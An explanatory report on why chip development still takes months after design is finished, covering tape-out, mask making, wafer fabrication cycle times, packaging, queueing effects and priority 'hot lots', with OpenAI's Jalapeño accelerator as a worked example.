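# Mask making, wafer fabrication, bring-up and respins: the fixed delays in chip development

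## From finished design to working chip: the steps and the terms

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring that connects them. The largest chips have many billions of transistors. Most companies that design advanced chips do not manufacture them. They send a finished layout to a foundry, a company that runs wafer factories (fabs) for its customers. The foundry makes a set of masks, which are patterned plates that transmit or reflect light to print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer, and then builds the chip layer by layer. The designers wait months to receive a chip, and it takes months more to learn whether it works well enough to sell. Often it does not, so they correct the layout and repeat much of the sequence.

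These delays matter more now that AI systems do a growing share of the design work. If design speeds up and manufacturing does not, the months after the layout is finished become a larger part of the time it takes to develop a new chip.

### The steps before tape-out

In *The EDA Primer*, a guide to chip-design software, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) divide the route from first plan to volume production into thirteen stages for an imagined AI accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. They call the list simplified, because in practice stages overlap and a fault found late sends engineers back to an earlier stage. The dependencies between the stages still hold.

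The work begins with a specification, which states what the accelerator is for and sets targets for its speed, power consumption and silicon area. This step requires little beyond a decision to fund the chip, though planners already approach suppliers at this point to secure wafers, memory and packaging. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, such as matrix units and on-chip memory, and simulate rough versions of them to settle their sizes, which requires the targets in the specification.

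In logic design, engineers turn the architecture into code. They use a language similar to a programming language to describe how data moves between the chip's registers at each tick of its clock. This description is called RTL, for register-transfer level. Work on a block can start once the architects have settled what it must do and how it connects to neighbouring blocks. Wong and colleagues estimate that, in most modern chips, the company writes only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL from scratch. The rest comes from older blocks and blocks licensed from other firms.

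Verification is the search for errors in that code. Simulators feed the design millions of random but legal inputs and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. For some blocks, software can also prove mathematically that a forbidden state never occurs. Verification starts a little after logic design, because it needs RTL to work on, and finishes later. It can take up to 70 per cent of a project's total effort, according to Wong and colleagues, and writing tests for the last rare combinations of events may take weeks. Once the tests have covered what the team planned and no serious fault remains open, the team freezes the RTL. After that, it accepts only bug fixes that have passed a formal review.

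The next step is physical layout. Software translates the RTL into logic gates, places each gate on the silicon and routes the wires between them. This requires stable RTL and the foundry's design kit, a package of rules and transistor data for one manufacturing process. The final checks, called sign-off, require the complete layout. They confirm that every signal arrives on time, that every part of the chip gets enough power and that the shapes obey the foundry's manufacturing rules. An advanced process has thousands of these rules.

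Programmers have to start writing firmware and drivers before the chip is made, so they use emulation, in which special hardware runs the chip design about a thousand times faster than a software simulation, though still far slower than the finished chip. They can boot an operating system on the emulated design months before any silicon exists.

Going from first RTL to finished layout used to normally take 18 months to two years, according to Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, in Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*. Ho had a faster method to promote, so the figure deserves some caution, but it shows the rough scale.

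### Tape-out

Tape-out is when the design team releases the finished layout for mask making. The name comes from the magnetic tape on which companies once sent the file. Before tape-out, an engineer can fix a wrong connection by editing a file and rerunning the checks, which may take days or, for a major change, weeks. If the engineer finds the error in a manufactured chip, the company also has to pay for new masks and wait for new wafers.

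An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues, and a further version of the chip adds months to the schedule. To limit the cost and delay, designers place spare gates in the layout in advance. A small logic fix can sometimes use these gates by changing only the wiring, which leaves most of the masks unchanged. Firmware can work around some other faults without new silicon. But a circuit error that neither firmware nor drivers can avoid stays in every chip until new wafers are made with new masks.

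Like corrections, improvements to a design have to wait for a tape-out. In an account of its work with the chip company AMD, OpenAI reports that its models rewrote parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor to improve its power, speed and area. AMD included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacture. It added others to its design files for future versions, and these cannot benefit customers until another tape-out.

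### The steps after tape-out

Once the layout is final, the foundry adjusts its shapes to compensate for the distortion that occurs when light prints features this small, and then makes the masks. Wafer fabrication needs these masks and uses them in order. Each layer of the chip sits on the one below, so the layers must be made in sequence no matter how many machines the fab has. Wafers move through the fab in lots, typically of 25 wafers, and the time from a lot's start to its finish is the fab cycle time.

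Published figures for this stretch are only roughly consistent. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in their overview, and later give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out until the first chips arrive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, put wafer fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes in February 2021, as quoted in an article on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Two to five months is a fair working range.

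A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip. The manufacturer tests each copy with fine probes, saws the wafer apart and mounts the working chips in packages. The package of an AI accelerator usually also holds stacks of memory, so packaging requires both the wafers and the memory to be ready. The trade body allowed up to six weeks for assembly, packaging and test.

The designers now have first silicon, the first chips from a new design. Bring-up is the initial work on these chips, from power-on until they run software. It overlaps with post-silicon validation, in which engineers test the chips to find design faults they missed before tape-out. Both need packaged chips, test boards and the software that programmers prepared through emulation, and together they take months.

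If validation reveals a fault too serious to leave in the chip, the company orders a respin, in which the foundry makes the chip again from corrected masks. Every version of the chip has a stepping number. First silicon is A0, A1 typically has small changes to the wiring, and B0 is a larger revision that usually requires a full new set of masks. Wong and colleagues judge that A0 rarely goes into production. Intel's long-delayed server processor Sapphire Rapids reached stepping E5.

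Volume production can start only once a stepping has passed its tests and the fab can make it with few enough defects. The production wafers then take months more to make. The accelerator also has to work on its circuit board and in its rack, with its drivers and operating system, before the company can ship it. Engineers do much of this testing with sample chips while validation is still going on.

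### Serial latency, throughput and the critical path

Suppose a baker kneads dough for 20 minutes, lets it rise for two hours and bakes it for 40 minutes. The two hours of rising are serial latency, which is time that must pass before the next step can begin, however many bakers and ovens the shop has. Throughput is the number of loaves the shop finishes per hour, and it grows with more bakers and ovens. A shop ten times the size can make ten times as many loaves, but each loaf still takes three hours.

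While the dough rises, the baker cooks the filling, which takes half an hour. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, here kneading, rising and baking, and its length sets the earliest time at which a loaf can be ready. The filling lies off the critical path, so a quicker recipe for it saves nothing. A machine that kneads the dough in one minute saves 19 minutes out of 180. (Chip engineers also use "critical path" for the slowest signal route in a circuit; here the phrase always has its project meaning.)

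A fab works much like the bakery. It has many lots in progress at once, so it can finish wafers every day even though each one takes months. A second fab of the same kind would double the throughput, but the first lot would arrive no sooner. Throughput and cycle time do affect each other, though. EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting in front of machines, so a fab can quite easily bring its cycle time close to the minimum if it accepts a lower production rate. Some of the delay therefore comes from the owners' choice to run an expensive factory at a higher rate.

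For the imagined accelerator, the critical path runs through logic design, verification, layout, masks, wafers, packaging, bring-up and validation. A respin adds most of these steps again. Firmware is normally not on the critical path unless the programmers fall so far behind that finished chips have to wait for it.

### If design became very fast

Even if design tools became very fast, manufacture would still delay a working chip by weeks. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports an extreme case of fast design. An AI agent started from a 219-word requirements document and in 12 hours, without human help, produced layouts for a small processor, which the paper describes as ready for tape-out. On one benchmark, the processor roughly equals a low-end Intel chip of 2011. A layout that passes software checks may still fail as a chip, but even if this one worked the first time,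 manufacture would take 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, more than a hundred times as long as the design took.

A full-size accelerator makes a better test, and fairly complete dates are available for OpenAI's first one, Jalapeño. The chip is meant for running finished AI models, not training new ones. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom, which mainly handled the physical design and manufacturing. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with OpenAI's own AI models doing part of the work, and said it believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. One summary line in the announcement gives the endpoint as "production", which comes much later than tape-out.

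Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, start earlier, counting about 16 months from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team, to tape-out. Tom's Hardware counts the nine months from the first RTL. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives the date when the first chips came back from the foundry.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | Shan and colleagues |
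| About February 2025 | First RTL | Nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First silicon arrives | Infobae |
| August 2026 | B0 stepping in the fab | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (plan) | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Production rises, mostly late in the year (plan) | Shan and colleagues |

In the Tom's Hardware interview, Ho says the work started in November 2025, but Shan and colleagues place the tape-out in that same month. Nine months from a November start would put tape-out in August 2026, after the first chips had come back, so the quoted date is probably a mistake. OpenAI also says it first used its models on the design in early 2025, which agrees with the table.

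The nine months are also an imperfect measure of what AI tools can do. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult techniques such as stacking chips, and that sign-off still ran on the standard commercial software. He would not promise that the next chip would also take nine months.

First silicon arrived about six months after tape-out, much longer than the usual 8 to 12 weeks. The elaborate package with its stacked memory may account for some of the difference. If the tools had cut design from nine months to one day, making it hundreds of times faster, the first chips would still have arrived about six months after the first line of RTL. That is two and a half times sooner than the actual fifteen months.

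Those first chips would still not have been ready for customers. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) listed production qualification and further software work as unfinished three months into bring-up. The B0 stepping, with roughly 25 per cent more performance per watt according to Shan and colleagues, was also still in the fab. The time better tools could save in this last stage depends on how much of it is engineering work and how much is waiting for chips from the fab.

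## Mask making and wafer processing: where the months go

For an advanced chip with stacked memory, first silicon arrives about six months after tape-out. Mask making adds only about two weeks, because the fab can start work before all the masks are ready. Wafer processing takes about three months, and testing and packaging take most of the rest. These are all estimates, because foundries keep their cycle times secret. The public figures come from surveys, equipment makers and journalists, and the most widely repeated ones date from 2017.

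### From layout to finished masks

In the fab, a machine called a scanner shines light through a mask and focuses the pattern onto the wafer. For many layers the light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), several times the width of the smallest features. A square corner on the mask therefore prints as a round one, and the end of a thin line prints too short. Software corrects for this in advance, in a procedure called optical proximity correction. It simulates the printed image, shifts the edges of the shapes on the mask and simulates again, until the image comes close to what the designers drew. It also adds bars that are too thin to print but sharpen the image of the shapes beside them.

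The next step is data preparation, in which software translates the corrected layout into instructions for the machine that draws the mask. How long this takes depends on the process generation, which the industry names after a length, such as 28nm or 7nm. Smaller numbers mean newer and denser processes, though the names no longer match any real dimension. In a 2017 survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group that promotes electron-beam technology, mask makers reported needing more than 21 hours for data preparation at 10nm and 7nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. Mistakes in this step were also the most common reason customers returned masks.

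Correction and data preparation are computing tasks, so spending more can shorten them. Germain Fenger of the software company Synopsys said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology* that suppliers are moving the work to graphics processors. They are also looking at ways to store earlier results, so a company ordering revised masks only has to recompute the parts that changed.

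The most advanced layers use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, so an EUV mask has to be a patterned mirror. Glen Scheid, an operations manager at the memory maker Micron, explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* that the mask shop maps all the flaws in the blank mirror before drawing the pattern, so that it can keep the pattern clear of them. Otherwise the finished mask may be impossible to repair.

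The mask writer then uses electrons to draw the pattern in a sensitive coating called the resist. A traditional writer has one beam, which it shapes into a small rectangle and flashes onto the resist, one rectangle at a time. Each extra shape adds time, and curves are especially slow because the machine has to build them from many thin rectangles.

A multi-beam writer divides the mask into a fine grid and sweeps a block of beams across all of it, switching each beam on or off at every point. The writing time therefore depends on the mask's area and how many electrons the resist needs, not on the number of shapes. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering reported that a new machine with 262,144 beams could write an optical mask in 10 hours, compared with 30 for a traditional writer. The mask in that comparison must be a complicated one, since a single beam can write a simple mask quickly. Mask makers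 later reported to the eBeam Initiative (2020) that writing a mask with a multi-beam writer took 12.14 hours on average.

This time can grow again. Chan-Uk Jeon of the mask maker Tekscend pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) that finer patterns tend to need a less sensitive resist, which takes longer to expose.

After writing, the shop develops and etches the mask. It then scans the mask for defects, confirms which suspicious spots are real, repairs them and checks the repairs. The lithography specialist Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that this cycle of inspection and repair is now the biggest technical bottleneck, since multi-beam machines have made writing much faster. Many parallel beams would help inspection too, but they are harder to use there. In writing, the electrons only have to hit the resist,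 while an inspection machine has to catch the electrons that come back and identify which beam each one came from.

Some masks fail, and the shop has to start again with a new blank. Makers reported a yield for EUV masks of 64.3 per cent in 2017 and 91 per cent in 2020. Once a mask passes, the shop ships it to the fab. The trip is usually short for EUV masks, because chipmakers make most of them in their own shops.

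### How long a mask takes

A mask's turnaround time is the time it takes to produce and ship it. In an eBeam Initiative survey that Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017, turnaround averaged 7.28 days at 28nm, 12.82 days at 16nm and 20nm, and 8.67 days at 14nm. Mask makers expected 9.52 days at 10nm and 7nm. The survey did not examine the causes, but Semiconductor Engineering guessed that turnaround rose at 16nm and 20nm because multiple patterning was new, and fell again as mask shops gained experience with it.

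In the next round, 28nm took about 6 days, and 10nm and 7nm took nearly 12. The two rounds differ by more than a day for 28nm, an old process, so the decimals mean little. Only about ten companies took part each year. In 2019 the average for processes from 7nm up to 11nm was 11 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

More recent figures are hard to find. The eBeam Initiative (2025) surveyed opinions at 51 companies, but its announcement contains no turnaround times. Respondents ranked mask writing as the top investment priority for 2026, narrowly ahead of inspection and repair. This is slightly at odds with Levinson's view that writing is no longer the slowest step, although companies may well spend the most on it anyway.

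EUV masks probably take longer than these averages. In the group's 2022 survey, reported by Semiconductor Digest, 70 per cent of respondents predicted that EUV masks in 2024 would still take longer than the most advanced optical masks did at the time. Scheid also says they take longer. Two weeks is a reasonable assumption for the first masks of a new chip, but may be slightly low.

Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that he hears far more concern from customers about delivery speed than about cost.

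### Starting wafers before the set is complete

In the 2017 survey, the average mask set at 7nm to 11nm had 76 masks. At 12 hours each, a single mask writer would need 38 days to write them all. A shop can use several writers at once, and the fab uses the masks in order, so it does not need them all at the start. If each layer takes 1.2 days, the fab reaches the sixtieth layer 71 days after the wafers start. The shop can therefore make the early masks first and deliver the rest while the wafers are being processed.

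Some companies also take advantage of this order by stopping wafers partway through the fab, usually before the last layers of wiring, and storing them. Pericom Semiconductor, a maker of fairly simple chips, could start wafers before choosing the masks that would finish them. It used to make many different products from the same stored wafers in as little as five weeks, according to EmbeddedRelated.

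Only the first few masks are therefore on the critical path, as long as the rest keep ahead of the wafers. If a later mask fails inspection and the shop has to remake it, the lot may have to wait.

### The loop in the fab

The fab repeats much the same steps for every layer of a chip. It cleans the wafer and deposits a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. It coats the film with resist, exposes the resist through the mask and develops it, which uncovers parts of the film. It etches those parts away, strips off the remaining resist and measures the result. For some layers it also fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, heats the wafer to repair the crystal or polishes the surface flat. An advanced process had 600 to 1,000 steps or more in 2017, and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave a maximum of 1,400 in 2021.

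Most of the steps are short. In jms_embedded's industry forum thread *Durations of process steps*, practitioners put exposure at more than 250 wafers an hour and polishing at 60 to 80. At those rates, a 25-wafer lot would need about 6 minutes for exposure and 19 to 25 minutes for polishing. Atomic layer deposition is much slower because it builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and certain deep etches in memory chips can take an hour per wafer. The posts are mostly anonymous, but the exposure speed agrees with the 275 wafers an hour that ASML, the main maker of exposure scanners, gave in 2017.

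These speeds leave out some of the time a lot spends at each machine, because its wafers travel together and the first has to wait until the last has gone through. Robert Leachman, who studies fabs at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer may spend only a minute under the scanner, but 45 minutes can pass before a robot can take the lot away.

The usual measure of a fab's speed is days per mask layer. *Understanding Lead Times*, from the electronic components trade association ECIA, defines a mask layer as all the work from one exposure to the next. Leachman put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best fabs at 0.8. EmbeddedRelated found higher estimates: 1.5 days from the chief technology officer of the foundry GlobalFoundries in 2017, 1.5 to 2 days from a Qualcomm engineer in 2019, and an average of 2.5 days in a 2010 survey. EmbeddedRelated's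 own estimate is 1 to 2 days, with the upper end more likely.

A process with 1,000 steps and 80 layers has about a dozen steps per layer. At 1.2 days per layer, each step takes a little over two hours on average. Most machines can process a wafer lot in far less time than that, and the lot spends most of the remaining time waiting for a free machine.

### Why layer counts rose, and what EUV changed

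The number of layers has roughly doubled since 28nm. Semiconductor Engineering gave the counts below in 2017, when 7nm was about to enter production and 5nm was still a forecast. The last two columns apply Leachman's range to these counts.

| Process | Mask layers | At 1 day per layer | At 1.5 days per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 40–50 | 40–50 days | 60–75 days |
| 14nm and 10nm | 60 | 60 days | 90 days |
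| 7nm | 80–85 | 80–85 days | 120–128 days |
| 5nm, without EUV | 100 | 100 days | 150 days |

The publication's own cycle times match the column for one day per layer, which is the optimistic end of the range. ECIA's guide repeats the same counts and times almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

Part of the increase came from transistors with a more complicated three-dimensional shape. Much of the rest came from multiple patterning. By about 20nm, neighbouring shapes were too close together for 193nm light to print cleanly in one exposure, so chipmakers began to divide the shapes of one layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches the first half of the pattern, then coats the wafer again and prints and etches the second half. According to David Abercrombie of the software company Mentor Graphics, this probably doubles the time for the layer, and three masks triple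 it.

Another method makes several lines from one exposure. The fab prints a line, coats its sides and removes the line, leaving the two coatings as thinner lines. It can repeat this to get four. The method avoids extra exposures but adds deposition and etching. A layer whose lines are quadrupled this way and then cut using three more masks could take 60 operations. A 7nm process needed twice as many deposition, etching and cleaning passes as a 16nm or 14nm process.

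EUV light has such a short wavelength that a single exposure can replace several optical ones. Michael Lercel of ASML predicted in 2017 that EUV would cut at least a month from the cycle time at 7nm. ASML sells the EUV machines, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

EUV can shorten cycle time even when its scanners process fewer wafers a day than optical ones. At about 1,000 wafers a day, a lot of 25 passes through an EUV scanner in 36 minutes, while each optical exposure it avoids would have required another round of coating, etching and cleaning, which takes a day or more. A reader of the article objected that EUV scanners were too slow to save any time. In four and a half days, one EUV machine would finish a layer on 4,500 wafers, while an optical machine that handled 5,000 a day would finish it on 7,500, even though it had to expose each wafer three times. This is a good argument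 about throughput, but it has little bearing on cycle time, which the slower scanner lengthens only if the fab has too few of them and lots have to queue.

EUV seems to have slowed the growth in cycle times without reversing it. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, written in October 2021, put the cycle time at about three months for 5nm, which used EUV. It predicted a much longer cycle time for 3nm, with 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer.

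Some of the saving may also disappear. In 2025 Ezequiel Russell of Micron told Semiconductor Engineering that, as far as he knew, every process in volume production still used single EUV exposures. But every company was developing some form of EUV multiple patterning for its next generation. Intel planned to avoid it at first by buying a new type of EUV scanner that prints finer detail.

### Cycle times at 3nm and 2nm

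No foundry seems to have published a cycle time for 3nm or 2nm. The nearest thing to an official statement came in October 2021 from C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the largest foundry. SemiAnalysis reported that he expected 3nm mass production to start in the second half of 2022 but revenue to follow only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers would spend so long in the fab. This is consistent with a cycle time of three months or more, but we can't calculate a precise figure because he did not give the month production would start.

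A journalist's more recent article, Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, reported in early 2026 that fabrication and packaging at TSMC together take around four to six months. The article is about demand for the 2nm process, which entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but it does not give separate times for each process. If packaging and testing take ten weeks, 7 to 16 weeks remain for the wafers. Seven weeks is hard to believe for a 2nm wafer, so the four-month figure probably describes chips with simpler packages.

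The first 2nm chips may also have taken longer to make than later ones will, because cycle times usually fall as a fab gains experience with a new process. SemiWiki reported in 2026 that TSMC uses AI to schedule its fabs and shorten production times, but did not say by how much.

TSMC also asks customers to pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. A company can do this while its engineers are still designing the chip, so the booking does not have to delay the first wafers. But a team that finishes its design much earlier than planned may find no capacity available.

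### Testing and packaging

The chips on a finished wafer still have to be packaged. For AI accelerators, the usual method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin connecting layer, the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to the circuit board.

In its *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes one to four weeks for testing the wafer and sawing it into chips, then about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten, for CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing. It uses these figures to estimate how many chips companies make each quarter, and warns that real times vary by chip and designer. The figures are for volume production, so a company may be able to get a few dozen prototypes through the line sooner.

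ECIA gives four to eight weeks for final assembly and testing of chips in general, and the Semiconductor Industry Association allows up to six weeks. An accelerator takes longer, partly because its package holds more parts. A failure at this stage is also expensive because it can ruin good processors and memory together.

The memory also takes months to make, but a different factory can make it while the processor is still in the fab, so it delays the schedule only if it arrives late.

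Analysts' figures that Epoch AI collected suggest that TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS packaging grew roughly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The added capacity lets TSMC package more chips and shortens the wait for a slot, but each package still has to go through the same bonding and testing steps.

### Adding up the wait

Wafers for a chip with 80 mask layers take 96 days in a fab that needs 1.2 days per layer. The table adds two weeks for the first masks and the times Epoch AI assumes for the steps after the fab. The fast case uses Leachman's 0.8 days per layer for the best fabs, and the slow case uses 2 days, the top of EmbeddedRelated's range.

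| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Wafer processing, 80 layers | 64 days | 96 days | 160 days |
| Wafer test and sawing | 7 days | 18 days | 28 days |
| Packaging, assembly and final test | 42 days | 56 days | 70 days |
| Total | 127 days | 184 days | 272 days |

The middle case comes to six months, about as long as OpenAI's Jalapeño took from tape-out to first silicon. Without the masks, it comes to 170 days (five and a half months), within Culpium's range. The agreement is encouraging, but one chip and one journalist's estimate cannot confirm the individual rows, because errors in different rows could cancel out.

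Wong and colleagues allow 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first chips, which looks too short for such a chip. Even 12 weeks (84 days) would not cover the 96 days of wafer processing. Their figure could still hold for a chip with fewer layers and a simple package, or for a wafer lot that the fab prioritizes.

The number of layers is also uncertain. The 2017 figure for 7nm was 80, and ECIA mentions more than 100 for the most powerful processors. Another 20 layers at 1.2 days each would add 24 days.

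Halving the time to make the first masks would save only a week, or about 4 per cent of the middle case. Cutting wafer processing from 1.2 to 0.8 days per layer would save 32 days, and a fab could do that without faster machines if it cut enough of the time wafers wait between them.

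## How much of the fab time is fixed

A wafer lot that takes 96 days to get through the fab spends most of that time in queues. It cannot finish faster than its raw process time, which is how long it would take if it never waited for a machine. The waiting time depends on how many lots the fab has in progress, how heavily it loads its machines and how irregularly they run.

### Processing time and waiting time

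Little's law, a theorem about queues, relates the cycle time to two numbers that a fab can easily count:

cycle time = lots in process / lots finished per month

Semiconductor Engineering gives an example from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor, which calculated cycle time by dividing the number of lots in process by the number started each month. A fab with 12,000 lots in process that starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. One reader objected that this method would hide a growing backlog in a fab that starts more lots than it finishes. Dividing by the number of lots finished each month gives the same answer if the number in process is stable.

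The law holds for any order of work and any pattern of arrivals. To reach a cycle time of two months at the same output of 4,000 lots a month, KLA-Tencor's fab would have to keep only 8,000 lots in process. Starting fewer lots would shorten the queues, but machines would then run out of work more often when an earlier one broke down, and output would fall. To maintain output, the fab would also need more machines or more reliable ones.

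The industry measures waiting with the X-factor, the cycle time divided by the raw process time. If a part waits 16 minutes for a machine that takes 8 minutes to paint it, the X-factor is 24/8, or 3. EmbeddedRelated gives 3 to 5 as typical for fabs, though its author says he is no expert. The reader who objected to KLA-Tencor's method wrote that fabs often aim for 2 to 3. In a 96-day cycle, processing takes 19 to 32 days at an X-factor of 3 to 5, and 48 days at an X-factor of 2.

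If each of 1,000 steps took 45 minutes, the time Leachman gave for a lot at the scanner, the raw process time would be 31 days. Many steps are faster and some are much slower, so this rough estimate shows only that about a month is plausible.

Fabs that make similar chips also differ widely in speed. Berkeley researchers measured five of them in 1999 and 2000 and found cycle times of 1.4 to 2.8 days per mask layer, according to EmbeddedRelated. The physics was much the same in all five, so most of the difference probably came from how the companies equipped and ran them.

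A fab can shorten even the raw process time by using smaller lots, because the wafers in a lot wait for each other at each machine.

### How queues grow at a busy machine

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait at a single machine:

average wait ≈ t × u/(1 − u) × (a² + s²)/2

Here t is the average time the machine takes per lot, and u is its utilisation, the share of its available time it spends working. The last factor measures irregularity. The number a is the standard deviation of the time between arriving lots divided by its average, and s is the same ratio for the processing times, including breakdowns. Both are 0 if lots arrive at regular intervals and all take the same time to process, and 1 in the standard model of random arrivals and random processing times.

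The table shows the effect of utilisation on a machine that takes 30 minutes per lot, with both ratios at 1.

| Utilisation | u/(1 − u) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 85% | 5.7 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 9 hours 30 minutes |

Raising a machine's utilisation from 85 to 95 per cent increases its output by 12 per cent but more than triples the time lots wait for it, because idle time can't be saved for later. If no lot arrives for an hour, the machine loses an hour of work. If five lots then arrive together, they have to queue, and a machine that is busy 95 per cent of the time has very little spare capacity to clear the queue.

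Rare breakdowns can cause as much waiting as processing times that vary from job to job. EmbeddedRelated simulated a server that usually finishes a job in 22 seconds but breaks down during about one job in ten, which raises the average to 30 seconds. The average wait was almost the same as for a server whose processing times vary randomly with the same average and standard deviation. If the processing time were constant and only the arrivals were random, the wait would be half as long. If the arrivals were also perfectly regular, no job would wait, even at 95 per cent utilisation.

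Unlike Kingman's single machine, a real fab has groups of similar machines that share a queue, which shortens the wait at a given utilisation. But each lot returns to the same groups for layer after layer, so lots can delay themselves, according to EmbeddedRelated. If a machine breaks down and lots pile up behind it, they move on together after the repair and can cause another queue when they come back for the next layer. New lots can also delay older ones that need the same machine.

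### Why owners accept the waiting

A fab with enough spare machines could run close to its raw process time, but the machines are expensive. Some already cost up to $7 million each in 2000, according to a paper from that year quoted by EmbeddedRelated.

A fab running well below capacity also has the same depreciation on its machines as a full one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. A fab that runs at 85 per cent of capacity instead of 95 makes about a tenth fewer wafers, so its fixed cost per wafer is 12 per cent higher.

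Most customers would gain little in return. A company that buys the same chip every month gets a delivery every month, whether each wafer takes 50 days or 100. The longer wait means it has to order earlier and forecast demand further ahead, but it can plan for that. But a company waiting for first silicon can't test its design until the wafers come out. Its few lots share the fab with thousands of production lots, and the owner sets the utilisation to suit production.

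### Hot lots

Instead of emptying the whole fab, the owner can let a few lots jump the queues. These are called hot lots, and fabs often have several levels of priority. Whenever a machine becomes free, software ranks the lots waiting for it. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, describe a typical order:

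1. Lots with a time limit, which would have to repeat the previous step if they waited too long
2. Super-hot lots
3. Hot lots
4. Lots that suit the machine's current setup
5. All other lots, ranked by a rule such as the earliest due date

A machine finishes its current lot before it takes the next, so even a super-hot lot may have to wait. At the highest priority, staff avoid this wait by holding other lots back. One poster in jms_embedded's thread described a lot that operators tracked through the whole fab so that each machine was free when the lot arrived. This slowed the entire line, and the fab offered only a few such slots a month.

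The poster quoted a price of $250,000 a day, but also said the service added less than 20 per cent to the cost of the masks for a 5nm chip. Two months at that price would come to $15 million, which is under 20 per cent only if the masks cost more than $75 million, so the fee was probably for each day saved. Another poster replied that hot lots are common in almost every fab and usually do much less harm, unless a machine needs a new setup. He thought high charges were often punitive. Many hot lots carry engineering wafers, which don't count towards the daily production target, so production managers want to discourage them.

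Priority changes which lots wait without adding capacity. The next table applies the standard model of a queue with two priority levels to a machine that takes 30 minutes per lot on average and is busy 90 per cent of the time.

| Share of lots that are hot | Wait for a hot lot | Wait for an ordinary lot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 5% | 28 minutes | 4 hours 43 minutes |
| 20% | 33 minutes | 5 hours 29 minutes |
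| 50% | 49 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes |
| All | 4 hours 30 minutes | – |

The average wait over all lots is four and a half hours in every row. When only 5 per cent of lots are hot, each hot lot waits about four hours less at each visit, and each ordinary lot waits 13 minutes more. When half are hot, ordinary lots wait almost twice as long as before. When all are hot, no lot waits less than before.

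In the model, the fab loses no machine time when it gives some work priority. If the fab lost 1 per cent of its capacity by keeping machines free and changing setups, utilisation would rise from 90 to about 91 per cent, and the average wait would grow by a further 11 per cent.

Published measurements of how much time hot lots save are hard to find. EmbeddedRelated reports the recollections of former employees of MOS Technology, which made the chips for the Commodore 64 home computer. Albert Charpentier, who led the design of those chips, remembered a fab time of six to eight weeks for normal lots and two to three weeks for hot lots. The first version of the graphics chip took little more than a week, because Commodore needed it for a trade show in January 1982. A maintenance worker at the same fab remembered two to three weeks for normal lots and 10 to 14 days for hot lots. Both people were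 recalling, decades later, a process with only seven masks, and their accounts differ on how much time priority saved.

The only modern figure is less encouraging. In jms_embedded's thread, the highest-priority lot still took about two months, compared with the three months SemiAnalysis gave for a normal 5nm lot. With EmbeddedRelated's X-factor of 3 to 5, a lot that hardly waited should have finished in 18 to 30 days. The poster was unsure where the fab had saved the time, so the two months may include mask making. If they don't, the X-factor at advanced fabs must be lower than 3 to 5, and more of the cycle time is fixed.

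### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that wants to start mass production of 2nm chips in 2027, plans to compete on speed. At a conference in August 2025, it promised a cycle time of 50 days, compared with a typical 120 days, and 15 days for hot lots (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). All three figures come from the company, and the 50 and 15 days are targets.

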